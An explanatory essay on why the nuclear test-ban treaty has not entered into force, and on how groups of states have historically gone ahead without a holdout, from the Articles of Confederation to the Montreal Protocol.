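The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere and for any purpose. By 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but it bound none of them because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires had not done so. Europe's holdouts mostly wanted reassurance or an exemption, which their partners could give. The states holding up the test ban object on national security grounds, and most are waiting for a rival to change its policy first.

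The treaty restricts what states can learn about their weapons but does not limit how many they have. A government that cannot test a new design has less reason to trust it, so a ban makes it harder for other countries to acquire nuclear weapons and for the nuclear powers to improve theirs. Under a 1963 treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already stopped testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but they continued testing underground.

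### How 44 states came to hold a veto

Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva talks in 1996, called entry into force the most contentious issue of their final stage. Koplow (2017), drawing on Ramaker's history of the talks, explains in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg* that no government wanted to give up testing while a rival stayed free to test, so the ban had to bind many states on the same day. Most delegations agreed that these had to include China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, whose other members give up nuclear weapons. Many delegations also insisted on India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed outside the NPT and either had nuclear weapons or could build them.

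The test ban's negotiators wanted to avoid a risk they had seen with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which required ratification by any 65 states. During the test ban talks, it looked as if the convention might take effect without the United States and Russia, which held by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons. Both soon ratified it.

Delegations proposed lists of 29 to 93 countries whose ratification would be required. According to Koplow, a core group of China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Egypt insisted on including every state of possible nuclear concern. The United States tried to soften the rule, and at one point suggested that ratification by 95% of the listed states should be enough. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Carlson, 2019) describes another American proposal, which would have let a majority of the ratifying states call a conference, once all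 five nuclear powers had ratified, to decide whether to waive the missing ratifications. Britain did not support a waiver. The Americans gave way because they feared ending up with no treaty, and most negotiators expected a delay of a few years at most.

Of the five states that insisted on the long list, Britain has ratified the treaty, China and Egypt have signed without ratifying, Pakistan has never signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The four other than Britain may have wanted a rule that would keep them from ever being bound. But their record is also consistent with sincerely wanting a ban and accepting it only if their rivals did too. Egypt's rival Israel and Pakistan's rival India have not ratified either.

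India had called for an end to nuclear testing since 1954, but it rejected this treaty. Its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, argued that the text did not oblige the nuclear powers to disarm by any date and left them free to improve their warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. India also wanted to keep the option of testing because it bordered Pakistan and a nuclear-armed China. It objected separately to being on the list of states that had to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. India had announced in June 1996 that it would not sign, yet the final text required its ratification. India regarded this as an attempt to force a treaty on a sovereign state. Koplow adds that India did not want the text to single it out as a problem.

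The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, but its negotiations ended without consensus on 9 August, according to *30 years later* (2026), an anniversary article by IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. India also refused to let the Conference forward the text to the UN General Assembly, so Australia submitted the same text to the Assembly as a national proposal. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya opposed.

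### The nine missing ratifications

Indonesia's ratification in February 2012 brought the total to 36 of the 44 listed states. Russia withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, which reduced the total to 35. Older accounts still give the number of missing states as eight, which was correct between those dates, and some recent articles are also unreliable on this point. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a Russian newspaper feature for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, counts Russia among 36 ratifiers and then mentions its withdrawal three sentences later. States outside the list have continued to join, including Tonga in July 2026. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a short explainer, gives totals of 188 signatures and 179 ratifications.

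Russia could easily withdraw its ratification because the treaty was not in force. Once it is in force, a party can leave only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme national interests, as NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains, and gives six months' notice. Until every required state has ratified, supporters therefore have to keep existing ratifications as well as win new ones.

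The states that have ratified the treaty meet about every two years to press the others to ratify. The dates below come from the *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) of the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) reports that three of the nine holdouts explained their positions or replied to one another at the September 2025 meeting.

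| State | Status | Declared reason | Whose move it awaits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed 24 September 1996 | Opponents in the Senate doubt that the arsenal would stay reliable and that monitors would catch cheats | Two-thirds of its own Senate |
| China | Signed 24 September 1996 | Says it supports the treaty and that its legislature is still considering it | Officially nobody's; some observers expect it to follow the United States |
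| Russia | Signed 24 September 1996, ratified 2000, withdrew 2023 | Wants the same status as the United States | The United States |
| Egypt | Signed 14 October 1996 | Wants every state in the NPT, and the nuclear powers to disarm | Israel and the nuclear powers |
| Israel | Signed 25 September 1996 | Gaps in monitoring in the Middle East, and the regional situation | Iran and other states in the region |
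| Iran | Signed 24 September 1996 | Set no condition at the 2025 meeting, but called Israel's warheads the greatest threat | Israel, by implication |
| India | Not signed | The treaty sets no date for nuclear disarmament | The nuclear powers |
| Pakistan | Not signed | Will not be bound while India is free to test | India |
| North Korea | Not signed | Says it needs nuclear weapons because the United States is hostile | The United States |

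A somewhat lower threshold would not have brought the treaty into force. Under the American proposal of 95%, a list of 44 countries would have needed 42 ratifications, and the treaty has never had more than 36 of them. A list of only the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons would still lack seven ratifications, since only Britain and France are currently ratifiers, and a list of only the five recognised nuclear powers would lack three. A threshold of four-fifths would have been met in 2012, but the treaty would then have taken effect without the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are most of the countries it was meant to restrain.

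### The US Senate and the return of testing threats

The United States was the first country to sign. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against; ratification needed 67. Opponents argued that the country might need test explosions to be sure that ageing warheads still worked, and that monitors might miss small secret tests. President Obama later promised to try again, but his officials concluded that they did not have the votes. The first Trump administration said in 2018 that it would not seek ratification. President Biden reversed that policy but took no further steps toward ratification.

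On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced he had directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) could not say exactly what he had ordered. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the warheads, already tests them in many ways without nuclear explosions, and some people thought Trump meant missile tests. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Trump also accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny.

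Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed explosive tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out about 1,030 nuclear tests and China 45, so China would probably learn far more from its next ten explosions than the United States would.

In the autumn of 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a "decoupled" nuclear test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock that seismometers would otherwise record. The experiment was meant to improve detection of the kind of test that China is alleged to be conducting, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). The treaty would allow such an experiment because it involves no nuclear explosion.

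When Russia withdrew its ratification, it promised not to test unless the United States did. In November 2026, Mikhail Ulyanov, its envoy to the international organisations in Vienna, repeated that Russia would respond proportionately to any test and said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, a Romanian news report).

### Why bargaining has failed

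Most entries in the table's last column are other states in the table. Pakistan is waiting for India, which wants the nuclear powers to disarm. Observers expect China, one of those powers, to move only after the United States, and Russia also says its position depends on Washington's. Because so many of these chains lead to the United States, supporters have long hoped that a yes vote in the Senate would prompt a series of other ratifications. Koplow reports speculation that China, and perhaps Israel, would soon follow, but he thinks India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea would need much larger political changes in their own regions.

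The Middle East shows why these changes are so hard to arrange. In 2025 Egypt said that pressing for the treaty's entry into force was not viable without also making NPT membership universal. Israel is the only state in the region outside the NPT, and it could join only by giving up its nuclear weapons. Israel said its decision on ratifying the test ban would depend on the overall regional situation, and that one of its main considerations was a robust verification system in the Middle East. It accused Iran of blocking inspections by the treaty's preparatory commission. Iran replied that Israel's arsenal, which it put at nearly 200 warheads, was the main obstacle to a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Egypt's condition therefore requires Israel to disarm, but Israel wants a safer region before it will give up even the right to test.

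Aircraft helped to settle Turkey's objection to Swedish membership of NATO, and support for joining the WTO helped to settle Russia's delay over Kyoto. Nobody can make comparable offers to the test ban's holdouts. Other countries can pay Egypt, but they cannot deliver the Israeli disarmament it wants. A concession that satisfied one holdout could also make another less willing to join. For example, if the United States offered Pakistan a security guarantee in return for its signature, India would have a new reason to keep the option of testing.

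The length of the list also limits what a concession to any one state can achieve. Russia's ratification brought the Kyoto Protocol into force, so the European Union got what it wanted in return for its concession. If Pakistan ratified the test ban tomorrow, eight required states would still be missing and the treaty would not enter into force. If each of the nine independently had an 80% chance of ratifying within the next ten years, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 13%. The odds would be better if one ratification prompted others, but refusals can also influence other states. The American refusal has already led Russia to withdraw its ratification.

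The holdouts also lose little while the treaty is stalled. Their rivals are refraining from tests anyway, and the monitoring network already operates. A state outside the treaty benefits from both and keeps its own right to test. The same difficulty arises in Kohnz's model, where states that would show restraint without an agreement weaken the threat behind a universal rule. Supporters of the ban could restore that threat only by ending their own moratoria or switching off the monitors, which most of them do not want to do.

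One promising moment came in September 1998, when the prime ministers of India and Pakistan told the General Assembly that they were prepared, on conditions, not to hold the treaty up. Both countries had tested that May and come under international sanctions. The US Senate's refusal to ratify a year later removed much of the pressure on them, since the United States had argued hardest for their signatures. It is impossible to know whether they would have signed otherwise. Pakistan proposed a bilateral test ban to India in 2016, which suggests that Pakistan, at least, is more concerned with India than with the other 42 states on the list.

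### What works without entry into force

Nuclear testing has almost stopped. In the fifty or so years before 1996, states carried out some 2,000 nuclear explosions, or roughly 40 a year. Since the General Assembly adopted the treaty that year, they have carried out ten tests. India and Pakistan each tested twice in May 1998. North Korea tested once each in 2006, 2009, 2013 and 2017, and twice in 2016. Some counts are slightly higher because India and Pakistan said they had exploded several devices at once.

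All ten tests came from the three listed states that never signed. No signatory has openly tested since 1996, although the United States claimed in 2020 that Russia had secretly carried out small tests with a nuclear yield. The treaty is not the only reason for this restraint. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before the Geneva talks had begun, and by then the Cold War was over. France and China are better evidence of the treaty's influence. France tested until January 1996 and China until the end of that July, and both stopped as the negotiations were ending.

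The signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna in November 1996, so that inspectors would have a working system on the day the treaty took effect. Its monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismometers detect shocks in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and other sensors record very low-pitched sound in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. According to the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (CTBTO, 2026), 293 stations and 14 laboratories were certified at the end of 2025. The network detected all six North Korean tests and also helps to warn of tsunamis.

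The network depends on the goodwill of its host countries. Koplow lists China, Egypt, India, Iran and Pakistan among the countries that were slow to build stations or unwilling to share data before entry into force, although the commission certified another Chinese station in 2025. Iran stopped transmitting in 2007. According to NTI, four of the six Russian stations that measure radioactivity went offline in August 2019 after an explosion at a Russian military site. Only 42 of the 89 host countries have an agreement in force with the commission on how it runs and maintains the stations. Some equipment is past its useful life, and in late 2025 the members froze the commission's budget in cash terms for two years.

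The most important missing part is inspection. If the treaty were in force, a party that suspected a secret explosion could ask for inspectors to visit the site. The organisation's 51-member executive council would have 96 hours to act on the request, and 30 members would have to vote in favour. The commission has written procedures and trained inspectors, and it planned a full-scale exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014, but it cannot inspect a real test site until the treaty is in force. The United States accuses Russia and China of cheating on their moratoria, yet all three have helped to keep the treaty out of force. Inspectors could otherwise check such accusations, though an inspection might not settle the matter, since a very small explosion leaves little trace.

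The signatories' legal duties are also uncertain. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention forbids a signatory to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, and in 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear explosion would do so under the test ban. The Security Council endorsed their judgement. But it is debatable whether the American statement of 2018 was clear enough to end this duty for the United States, and some lawyers argue that the long delay in the treaty's entry into force has weakened the duty for states that have ratified. Sweden insisted in 2025 that Russia must still respect the treaty as a signatory. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, so Article 18 does not apply to them.

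### Ways round the list

Provisional application describes the present situation fairly well, although the negotiators deliberately avoided the term. The signatories put some parts of the treaty, mainly the monitoring network, into practice under a separate resolution. Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, considers going further and applying the whole treaty provisionally, so that inspections could begin among the states that agreed. He thinks this would need a consensus among the ratifying states to avoid splitting them, and that consensus is unlikely. Some experts also fear that provisional application would provide "a screen behind which nonparties could hide", since a reluctant state has less reason to ratify when more of the treaty already works.

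A more modest version of provisional application would cover only Article I, which contains the ban itself. Willing states could declare, one after another, that they considered themselves legally bound by it. Carlson finds both this and unilateral declarations more practical. A unilateral declaration can also bind a state if the state makes it publicly and intends it to be binding. He hopes that a growing group would put pressure on the rest. But the first to volunteer would probably be states without nuclear weapons that have already promised in the NPT not to acquire any. Because a state can easily end provisional application, it would also offer little protection against a government that had decided to test.

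The Security Council could in theory pass a binding resolution that bans tests by all states, including those that have never signed the treaty. But the United States, Russia and China can each veto it, and Carlson doubts that the five permanent members would agree.

Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposes a second treaty, because states cannot amend the list until the test ban is in force, and even then a single vote against an amendment would defeat it. Willing states would conclude an "Implementing Agreement", modelled on the 1994 agreement that rescued the Law of the Sea Convention. It would incorporate the whole test ban by reference and change only the rule on entry into force. Each state could choose to be bound at once, to wait a year and see who else joined, or to keep the original condition that all 44 must ratify. A state could change its choice later, and could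 join by signature alone if its constitution allowed.

The main advantage is that states could set their own conditions for being bound. The United States could announce that it would be bound as soon as Russia and China were, without waiting for North Korea. The bargain among nine holdouts would become several smaller ones, and a concession to one state would be worth making because each bargain could produce a result by itself.

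Koplow admits that the scheme is cumbersome. A copy of the treaty would take legal effect while the original remained out of force. The organisation in Vienna would be fully established for some members and still preparatory for others. Some parliaments would have to vote again, and an American president who had managed to win the Senate's consent to the original treaty might have to ask for it a second time. Carlson's warning about divisions applies here too, because states that ratified on the understanding that their rivals would be bound may not want to ease the pressure on those rivals.

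Membership is a bigger problem. When Koplow wrote in 2017, Russia was still a ratifier and could have been a founding member along with Britain and France. Today Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states likely to join at the start, and neither has tested for thirty years, so inspectors would gain access to countries that nobody suspects of testing. The agreement would still replace those states' moratoriums with a permanent legal duty and create a working inspection system that others could join later. But it would do nothing soon about the American, Russian and Chinese sites that cause the present alarm.

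Koplow answers that arms control treaties usually start small and grow. The NPT had 38 ratifications by 1970, and China and France joined in 1992. The 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America required universal ratification but let each state waive that condition for itself. Within eight years it was in force for about three-quarters of the eligible states. Argentina, Brazil and Chile joined fully in 1994, and Cuba was the last to join, in 2002. These cases show that hesitant states may join a treaty that is already working, but they give less reason to expect that determined objectors will. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT and North Korea has left it, and all four are among the nine states whose ratification the test ban still needs.

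## Going ahead without the holdout

Other groups have gone ahead without a holdout and done better than Koplow's plan for the test ban seems likely to do. The American states replaced an agreement that required unanimous consent to amend, and the last holdout joined less than two years after the ninth state ratified the new constitution.

### Ways round a veto

Willing states can replace the old agreement with one that needs fewer ratifications, make a separate treaty alongside it, change the text to resolve the holdout's objection, or put states that stay out at a disadvantage.

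| Way round the veto | Is it lawful? | Who can start it? | What does the excluded state lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agreement with a lower threshold | Yes, if the old one is not in force; otherwise ending the old one normally needs every party's consent | Any group large enough to meet the new threshold | Its veto, and the benefits of the old agreement if the others stop applying it |
| Separate treaty among the willing | Usually, if it respects the outsider's existing rights | Any two or more states | A say in the new rules, and any benefits that go only to members |
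| Changed text | Yes, for the states that accept it | Usually the treaty's supporters, after talks with the holdout | Little, unless the new text reserves benefits for members |
| Penalties for staying out | It depends on what the penalising states have promised the outsider | States that have something the outsider wants | Trade, money or protection |

Going ahead is legally simplest when the old agreement has not entered into force, because the holdout then has few rights under it. Once a treaty is in force, Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties end it only as its terms provide or with the consent of all parties. Under Article 41, a smaller group can still change the treaty among themselves if it permits this. If the treaty does not address such changes, they must leave the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose intact. Members of the group still owe the holdout whatever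 they promised it under the old treaty.

A state may withhold something it never promised, such as aid or an arms sale. A trade ban is less clearly allowed, since it may break a trade agreement that both countries have joined.

### Maryland and the western lands

The Continental Congress, which ran the American war against Britain, sent the Articles of Confederation to the thirteen states in November 1777. Seven states proposed amendments, and Congress rejected them all in June 1778, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Ratification of the Articles of Confederation by the States* (2024). Ten states had signed by the end of July.

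Maryland wanted Congress to control the land west of the Appalachian Mountains. Seven states claimed parts of it under colonial charters and treaties with Native Americans, and Virginia's claim alone covered about 230 million acres. The six states without such claims feared that the others would dominate the union and wanted Congress to sell the land to pay war debts. Werther (2022), in *The Articles of Confederation and Western Expansion*, attributes Maryland's stand more to jealousy of Virginia and the hopes of land speculators than to foresight. Maryland proposed an amendment under which Congress would appoint commissioners to limit the western boundaries of the states with claims. Five states voted for it, six voted against it and New York's delegates split, according to records from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (2024).

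New Jersey signed in November 1778 and Delaware in February 1779. Delaware's legislature still objected to some parts, but it ratified "in firm reliance" that the other states would in time remove them, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Delaware Signs* (2024). Maryland held out for two more years.

The other states considered confederating without Maryland. In May 1779 Virginia's delegates offered to confederate with any willing state or states. North Carolina's delegates forwarded the offer in *Letter from John Penn, Thomas Burke, and William Sharpe to Richard Caswell* and urged their assembly to respond quickly, without recommending an answer. Several state governments passed resolutions in favour of a union without Maryland, according to *Why did the Continental Congress adopt the Articles of Confederation*. But Burke and other congressmen persuaded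 their governments not to go ahead, arguing that a union of fewer than thirteen states would be weak, divided and open to foreign manipulation.

The plan would probably have been lawful because Article VI of the Articles was not yet in force. That article, in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives publishes, forbids two or more states from forming a separate confederation without Congress's consent. The states could also wait, since Congress was already running the war without a ratified constitution.

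Pressure and concessions together ended Maryland's delay. In the autumn of 1780 Congress asked the states to give up their western claims and promised to use the land for the common benefit. On 2 January 1781 Virginia offered its territory north-west of the Ohio River, with conditions. Meanwhile, British ships were raiding Chesapeake Bay. Washington College's *March 1, 1781* recounts that when Maryland asked for help from the French navy, the French minister, Luzerne, replied that the state should ratify the Articles.

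Maryland's legislature authorised ratification on 2 February 1781, saying that the enemy was drawing hope from the state's refusal and that the French ally wanted it to join. It also declared that it was not giving up any of its claim to the western land, as the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Maryland Signs, 1 March 1781* (2024) records. The Articles took effect when Maryland's delegates signed a month later.

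When Maryland signed, it had to trust the other states to give up the land. Virginia had attached eight conditions to its offer, which Documenting the American South reproduces with Congress's reply of 1783. Congress accepted most of them but refused to guarantee Virginia's remaining territory, because that would have meant judging whether Virginia owned it. Virginia then changed its terms, and Congress accepted the land on 1 March 1784 (State of Indiana, *The Virginia Cession*), exactly three years after Maryland signed. The other states had a chance to proceed without Maryland but accommodated it instead.

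### Two import duties

Congress had no power to tax. It printed money for the first five years of the war, but by 1780 the currency had lost so much value that Congress stopped issuing it and relied on contributions from the states. On 3 February 1781, the day after Maryland's legislature voted to ratify, Congress asked the states for power to collect a 5% duty on imports to pay the war debt. If fighting prevented a legislature from meeting, the duty would begin once the other states had agreed. But Maryland's ratification brought the Articles into effect less than a month after the request. The request then became an amendment to the Articles and needed the approval of all thirteen states, as the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024) explains.

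By the autumn of 1782 only Rhode Island had not agreed to the proposed federal tax. It depended on trade and did not want to lose the revenue from its own import duties, according to EBSCO. It also objected that the tax would violate its sovereignty. The other states tried to persuade it, but in December Virginia withdrew its consent and the proposal died.

Congress tried again in April 1783 with a duty that would last only twenty-five years and be collected by state-appointed officials. Nothing would take effect until every state had agreed. After that, no state could withdraw unless all the states or a majority in Congress consented, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). This rule would not have prevented a withdrawal like Virginia's, which came while one state had still not agreed.

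New York had accepted the 1781 duty while British troops occupied New York City. It had much more to lose once it regained its port. Johnson reports in *Impost Begat Convention* that a state duty on goods entering the harbour supplied between a third and more than half of New York's revenue. People in New Jersey, Connecticut and other neighbouring areas paid part of this duty because their imports came through the port. New York's breakdown payoff had therefore risen sharply between the two proposals.

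New York agreed to the new duty only if state officials collected it and the state could pay Congress in its own paper money. Congress most urgently needed to repay Dutch lenders, which it could not do with New York's paper. If it accepted that paper, it would also have to accept weaker currencies from other states. Congress therefore treated the conditions as a refusal.

Other states had added conditions too. Massachusetts insisted on jury trials in its own courts and on limits to searches, and Connecticut, Delaware and Maryland required the regulations to respect their constitutions. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Incorporation of State-Guaranteed Rights unto the Confederation Government, 1783–1786* (2024) reprints a 1787 newspaper essay whose anonymous writer claimed that no state had adopted Congress's plan in full. The writer was defending New York, but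 the other states' conditions suggest that Congress might have faced further disputes even if New York had given way. Without the duty, Congress went back to asking the states for contributions. Its 1786 request brought in no money, according to Johnson.

### Nine states out of thirteen

In 1787 delegates from twelve states met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles and wrote a new constitution instead. It gave Congress its own power to tax. Its Article VII made ratification by nine states enough to establish it among the states that ratified.

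The delegates did not expect unanimity. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts argued against waiting for all thirteen states because New York was too attached to taxing its neighbours. Johnson points out that supporters could reach nine states without Rhode Island, Virginia or New York, the three that had blocked a duty. He also thinks the Articles might have survived with minor changes if Congress had obtained its duty, though he admits this is speculation. On this view, New York protected its revenue for a few years but then lost it, along with its veto.

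The lower threshold also meant that a state refusing the Constitution would be left outside the union once nine others had ratified it, whereas a state refusing an amendment to the Articles had kept its place. New Hampshire became the ninth to ratify, on 21 June 1788, and Virginia followed four days later.

New York's convention was meeting at the time. Voters had elected 46 opponents of the Constitution and 19 supporters, but the convention ratified it in July by 30 votes to 27. Some opponents asked for binding amendments, but they had little bargaining power because the new government could start without New York. New York City might also have left the state and joined the union by itself. The farming region around Albany would then have been landlocked and had to pay the city's import duties. North Carolina refused at first and joined in November 1789, after the new government had begun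 work.

### The dispute over legality

The Constitution seems to break the Articles' rules. Article XIII declared the union perpetual and required every state legislature to confirm any change, but the framers required ratification by only nine states, through specially elected conventions. Congress had called the Philadelphia meeting only to revise the Articles. It sent the new text to the states without endorsing it, so it is doubtful that Congress gave the consent Article VI required for a separate confederation. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Neal Katyal conclude that the founders acted illegally and relied on popular support to make up for it.

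James Madison answered these objections in *The Federalist*, the essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay to promote ratification. In No. 40 he argued that the convention had only made a proposal, which had no force until the people approved it. He also thought it absurd that a majority in Rhode Island, which had about one-sixtieth of the American people, should be able to stop everyone else. In No. 43 he compared the Articles to a treaty, where a breach by one party frees the others. The states had broken the Articles repeatedly, notably by failing to pay. Akhil Amar, another legal scholar, defends the Constitution's legality on similar grounds.

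Madison's first argument answers the charge that the convention exceeded its instructions, but it does not explain why nine states could then act on the proposal. Rhode Island's veto was unfair, which was a good reason to change Article XIII, but all thirteen states had agreed to that article. The argument from breach is better, but it would have let any state declare itself free whenever it liked, because nearly every state was behind with its payments. Under modern treaty law, which is stricter, the other parties can end a multilateral treaty after a serious breach only if they all agree. The critics have the stronger case on the text of the Articles alone. The question lost most of its practical importance once all thirteen states had ratified the Constitution.

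### Rhode Island joins

Rhode Island's legislature refused three times to send delegates to Philadelphia. In March 1788 it put the Constitution to a popular vote instead of calling a convention, and voters rejected it by 2,714 to 238. Many supporters of the Constitution boycotted the vote, particularly in the ports of Providence and Newport (Kaminski, Schoenleber and colleagues, *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution*, 2013).

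Money was a large part of the dispute. The Constitution prohibited states from issuing paper money, which the governing Country party was using to pay off the state's war debt. The paper money had lost much of its value, and the legislature had made refusing it a crime, as Small State Big History describes. In January 1790, with the debt paid, the legislature finally called a convention, which met in March and adjourned without a decision.

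On 18 May the US Senate passed a bill to ban trade with Rhode Island, and the House of Representatives began to debate it the next day. Rhode Island's convention met again and ratified on 29 May by 34 votes to 32, before the bill could become law. Constituting America's *Rhode Island* credits the bill with helping the merchants of Providence and Newport to win a majority. That is plausible, because the vote was close and the state depended on commerce. But Rhode Island no longer needed its paper money to pay the debt, and Congress had already answered another objection by sending the Bill of Rights to the states, so Rhode Island might have joined later even without the threat.

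The other states could easily have carried out the threat. A ban would have done the twelve states little harm, because merchants could use other ports, but it would have cut Rhode Island off from its neighbours.

### Rewriting the rules for the seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea placed mining of the deep seabed under an international authority. The United States and other industrialised countries objected to terms that could require mining companies to share their technology, allow the authority to limit production, and let later amendments bind states that had not accepted them. By November 1993 sixty countries, nearly all of them developing, had ratified the Convention, which was enough to bring it into force a year later. These countries could have gone ahead with the original text, but the authority would have lacked most of the states with the money and companies to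 mine.

The states agreed to change the text instead, after informal talks that the UN Secretary-General began in 1990. The 1994 agreement removed the duty to share technology and the limits on production. It also gave industrialised countries more control over the authority's decisions and budget, and reserved a council seat for the state with the largest economy, the United States.

The drafters called this an agreement on the Convention's "implementation", which avoided the amendment procedure. In substance it was an amendment, since it prevailed over the Convention wherever the two conflicted. The General Assembly adopted it by 121 votes to none. States that had already ratified the Convention still had to accept the change, but they could sign under a simplified procedure and become bound unless they objected within a year. For states that had not yet ratified the Convention, ratifying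 it also meant accepting the agreement.

The agreement needed 40 states to join before it could take effect, including at least seven with early investments in seabed exploration, five of them developed countries. It met these conditions in 1996. Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997.

The United States still did not join. It signed the 1994 agreement, and President Clinton sent both treaties to the Senate, but the full Senate has never voted on them. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to prevent ratification. Turkey and Venezuela also did not join, mainly over maritime boundaries, which the new text did not address.

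The change in the text persuaded most industrialised countries to join, but it gave the United States, the most powerful holdout, too little reason to do so. As a non-party, the United States cannot take its reserved seat or sponsor mining through the authority. But it accepts most of the Convention's rules on navigation as customary law, and its ships rely on them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction.

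### Europe's Fiscal Compact

In December 2011, during the euro's debt crisis, most EU governments wanted to write stricter budget rules into the Union's treaties. The British prime minister, David Cameron, demanded safeguards for Britain's financial industry in return, and when the others refused, he blocked the change. In March 2012, 25 of the 27 members, all except Britain and the Czech Republic, signed a separate treaty. Its Fiscal Compact requires countries that use the euro to keep their budgets close to balance and to put that rule into national law.

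The 25 could do this lawfully because their own treaty left the EU's treaties unchanged and gives way to EU law wherever the two conflict. Britain questioned whether they could use institutions that belonged to all 27 members. The EU's treaties already allowed the Court of Justice to decide disputes that members agreed to send to it. In November 2012, in a case about the euro area's rescue fund, the Court accepted that a group of members could give the Commission tasks outside the EU's legal framework, as long as the tasks did not change the Commission's essential role.

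The signatories also avoided creating new vetoes by requiring only 12 of the 17 countries that then used the euro to ratify the treaty, which entered into force in January 2013. From that March, only countries that had ratified it could get new help from the rescue fund. Irish voters had rejected the treaties of Nice and Lisbon at the first attempt, but they approved this one in a single vote, with about 60% in favour. Rejecting it would not have stopped the other countries, and could have left Ireland without access to emergency loans.

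Britain did not use the euro or the rescue fund, so it had little reason to join and never did. The Czech Republic joined in 2019, after a change of government. Cameron kept Britain out of the new rules but did not get the safeguards he had demanded.

### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join from the start. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. These chemicals included the CFCs then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The Protocol also provided for restrictions on trade in products that contained the chemicals, and possibly in products made using them. A non-party could escape the trade restrictions by showing that it met the Protocol's limits on the chemicals.

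Barrett argues that the threat to stop trading with outsiders was credible mainly because of "trade leakage". If members produce less of a chemical, factories elsewhere may produce more. Stopping that trade therefore protects the result of the members' own cuts, whereas an ordinary trade sanction may only harm both sides.

The restrictions also made membership more attractive as more countries joined. A country that trades mostly with non-parties loses little by staying out, but once most of its suppliers and customers have joined, it does better by joining too. The Protocol could not take effect until countries representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption had ratified it, so the restrictions were certain to begin with a large bloc of members.

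By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Protocol. Barrett credits the threat of trade restrictions with deterring countries from staying out, but this is hard to prove, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. For example, the parties never restricted trade in goods made with the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the import ban began and before the export ban. But both had held out for financial help, and in June 1990 the parties had agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' costs, so either the trade measures or the fund could explain when they joined.

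South Korea is better evidence for the effect of trade. It exported cars and electronics, and it joined in 1992 without taking money from the fund. Substitutes for CFCs were also becoming available, which made joining cheaper for everyone. The trade measures probably raised membership, but the record cannot show by how much.

Barrett thinks payments alone could have achieved little, because someone would still have had to make the rich countries keep paying. He reports that when Russia threatened not to comply with the Protocol, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions and Russia backed down. He considers the restrictions a fairly obvious breach of world trade rules against discrimination. No country had complained by 1999, when he wrote, and once every state had joined the Protocol, there were no outsiders left to complain.

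### What makes going ahead work

These groups went ahead successfully when they could get most of the benefit without the holdout or could make exclusion harmful to it. The first condition makes going ahead worthwhile but does not bring the holdout in. Countries that used the euro could restrain one another's budgets without Britain, which lost little and stayed out. The American states could collect import duties without Rhode Island, which depended on trade with them and so had strong reasons to join. The seabed convention's supporters could not get most of the benefit without the industrialised countries, so they had to change the text first.

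The outsider must lose more from a penalty than it gains by staying out. In the ten-state calculation, the objector would have to lose more than 11, and the penalty would be worth imposing only if the other nine states lost less than 9 in total by imposing it.

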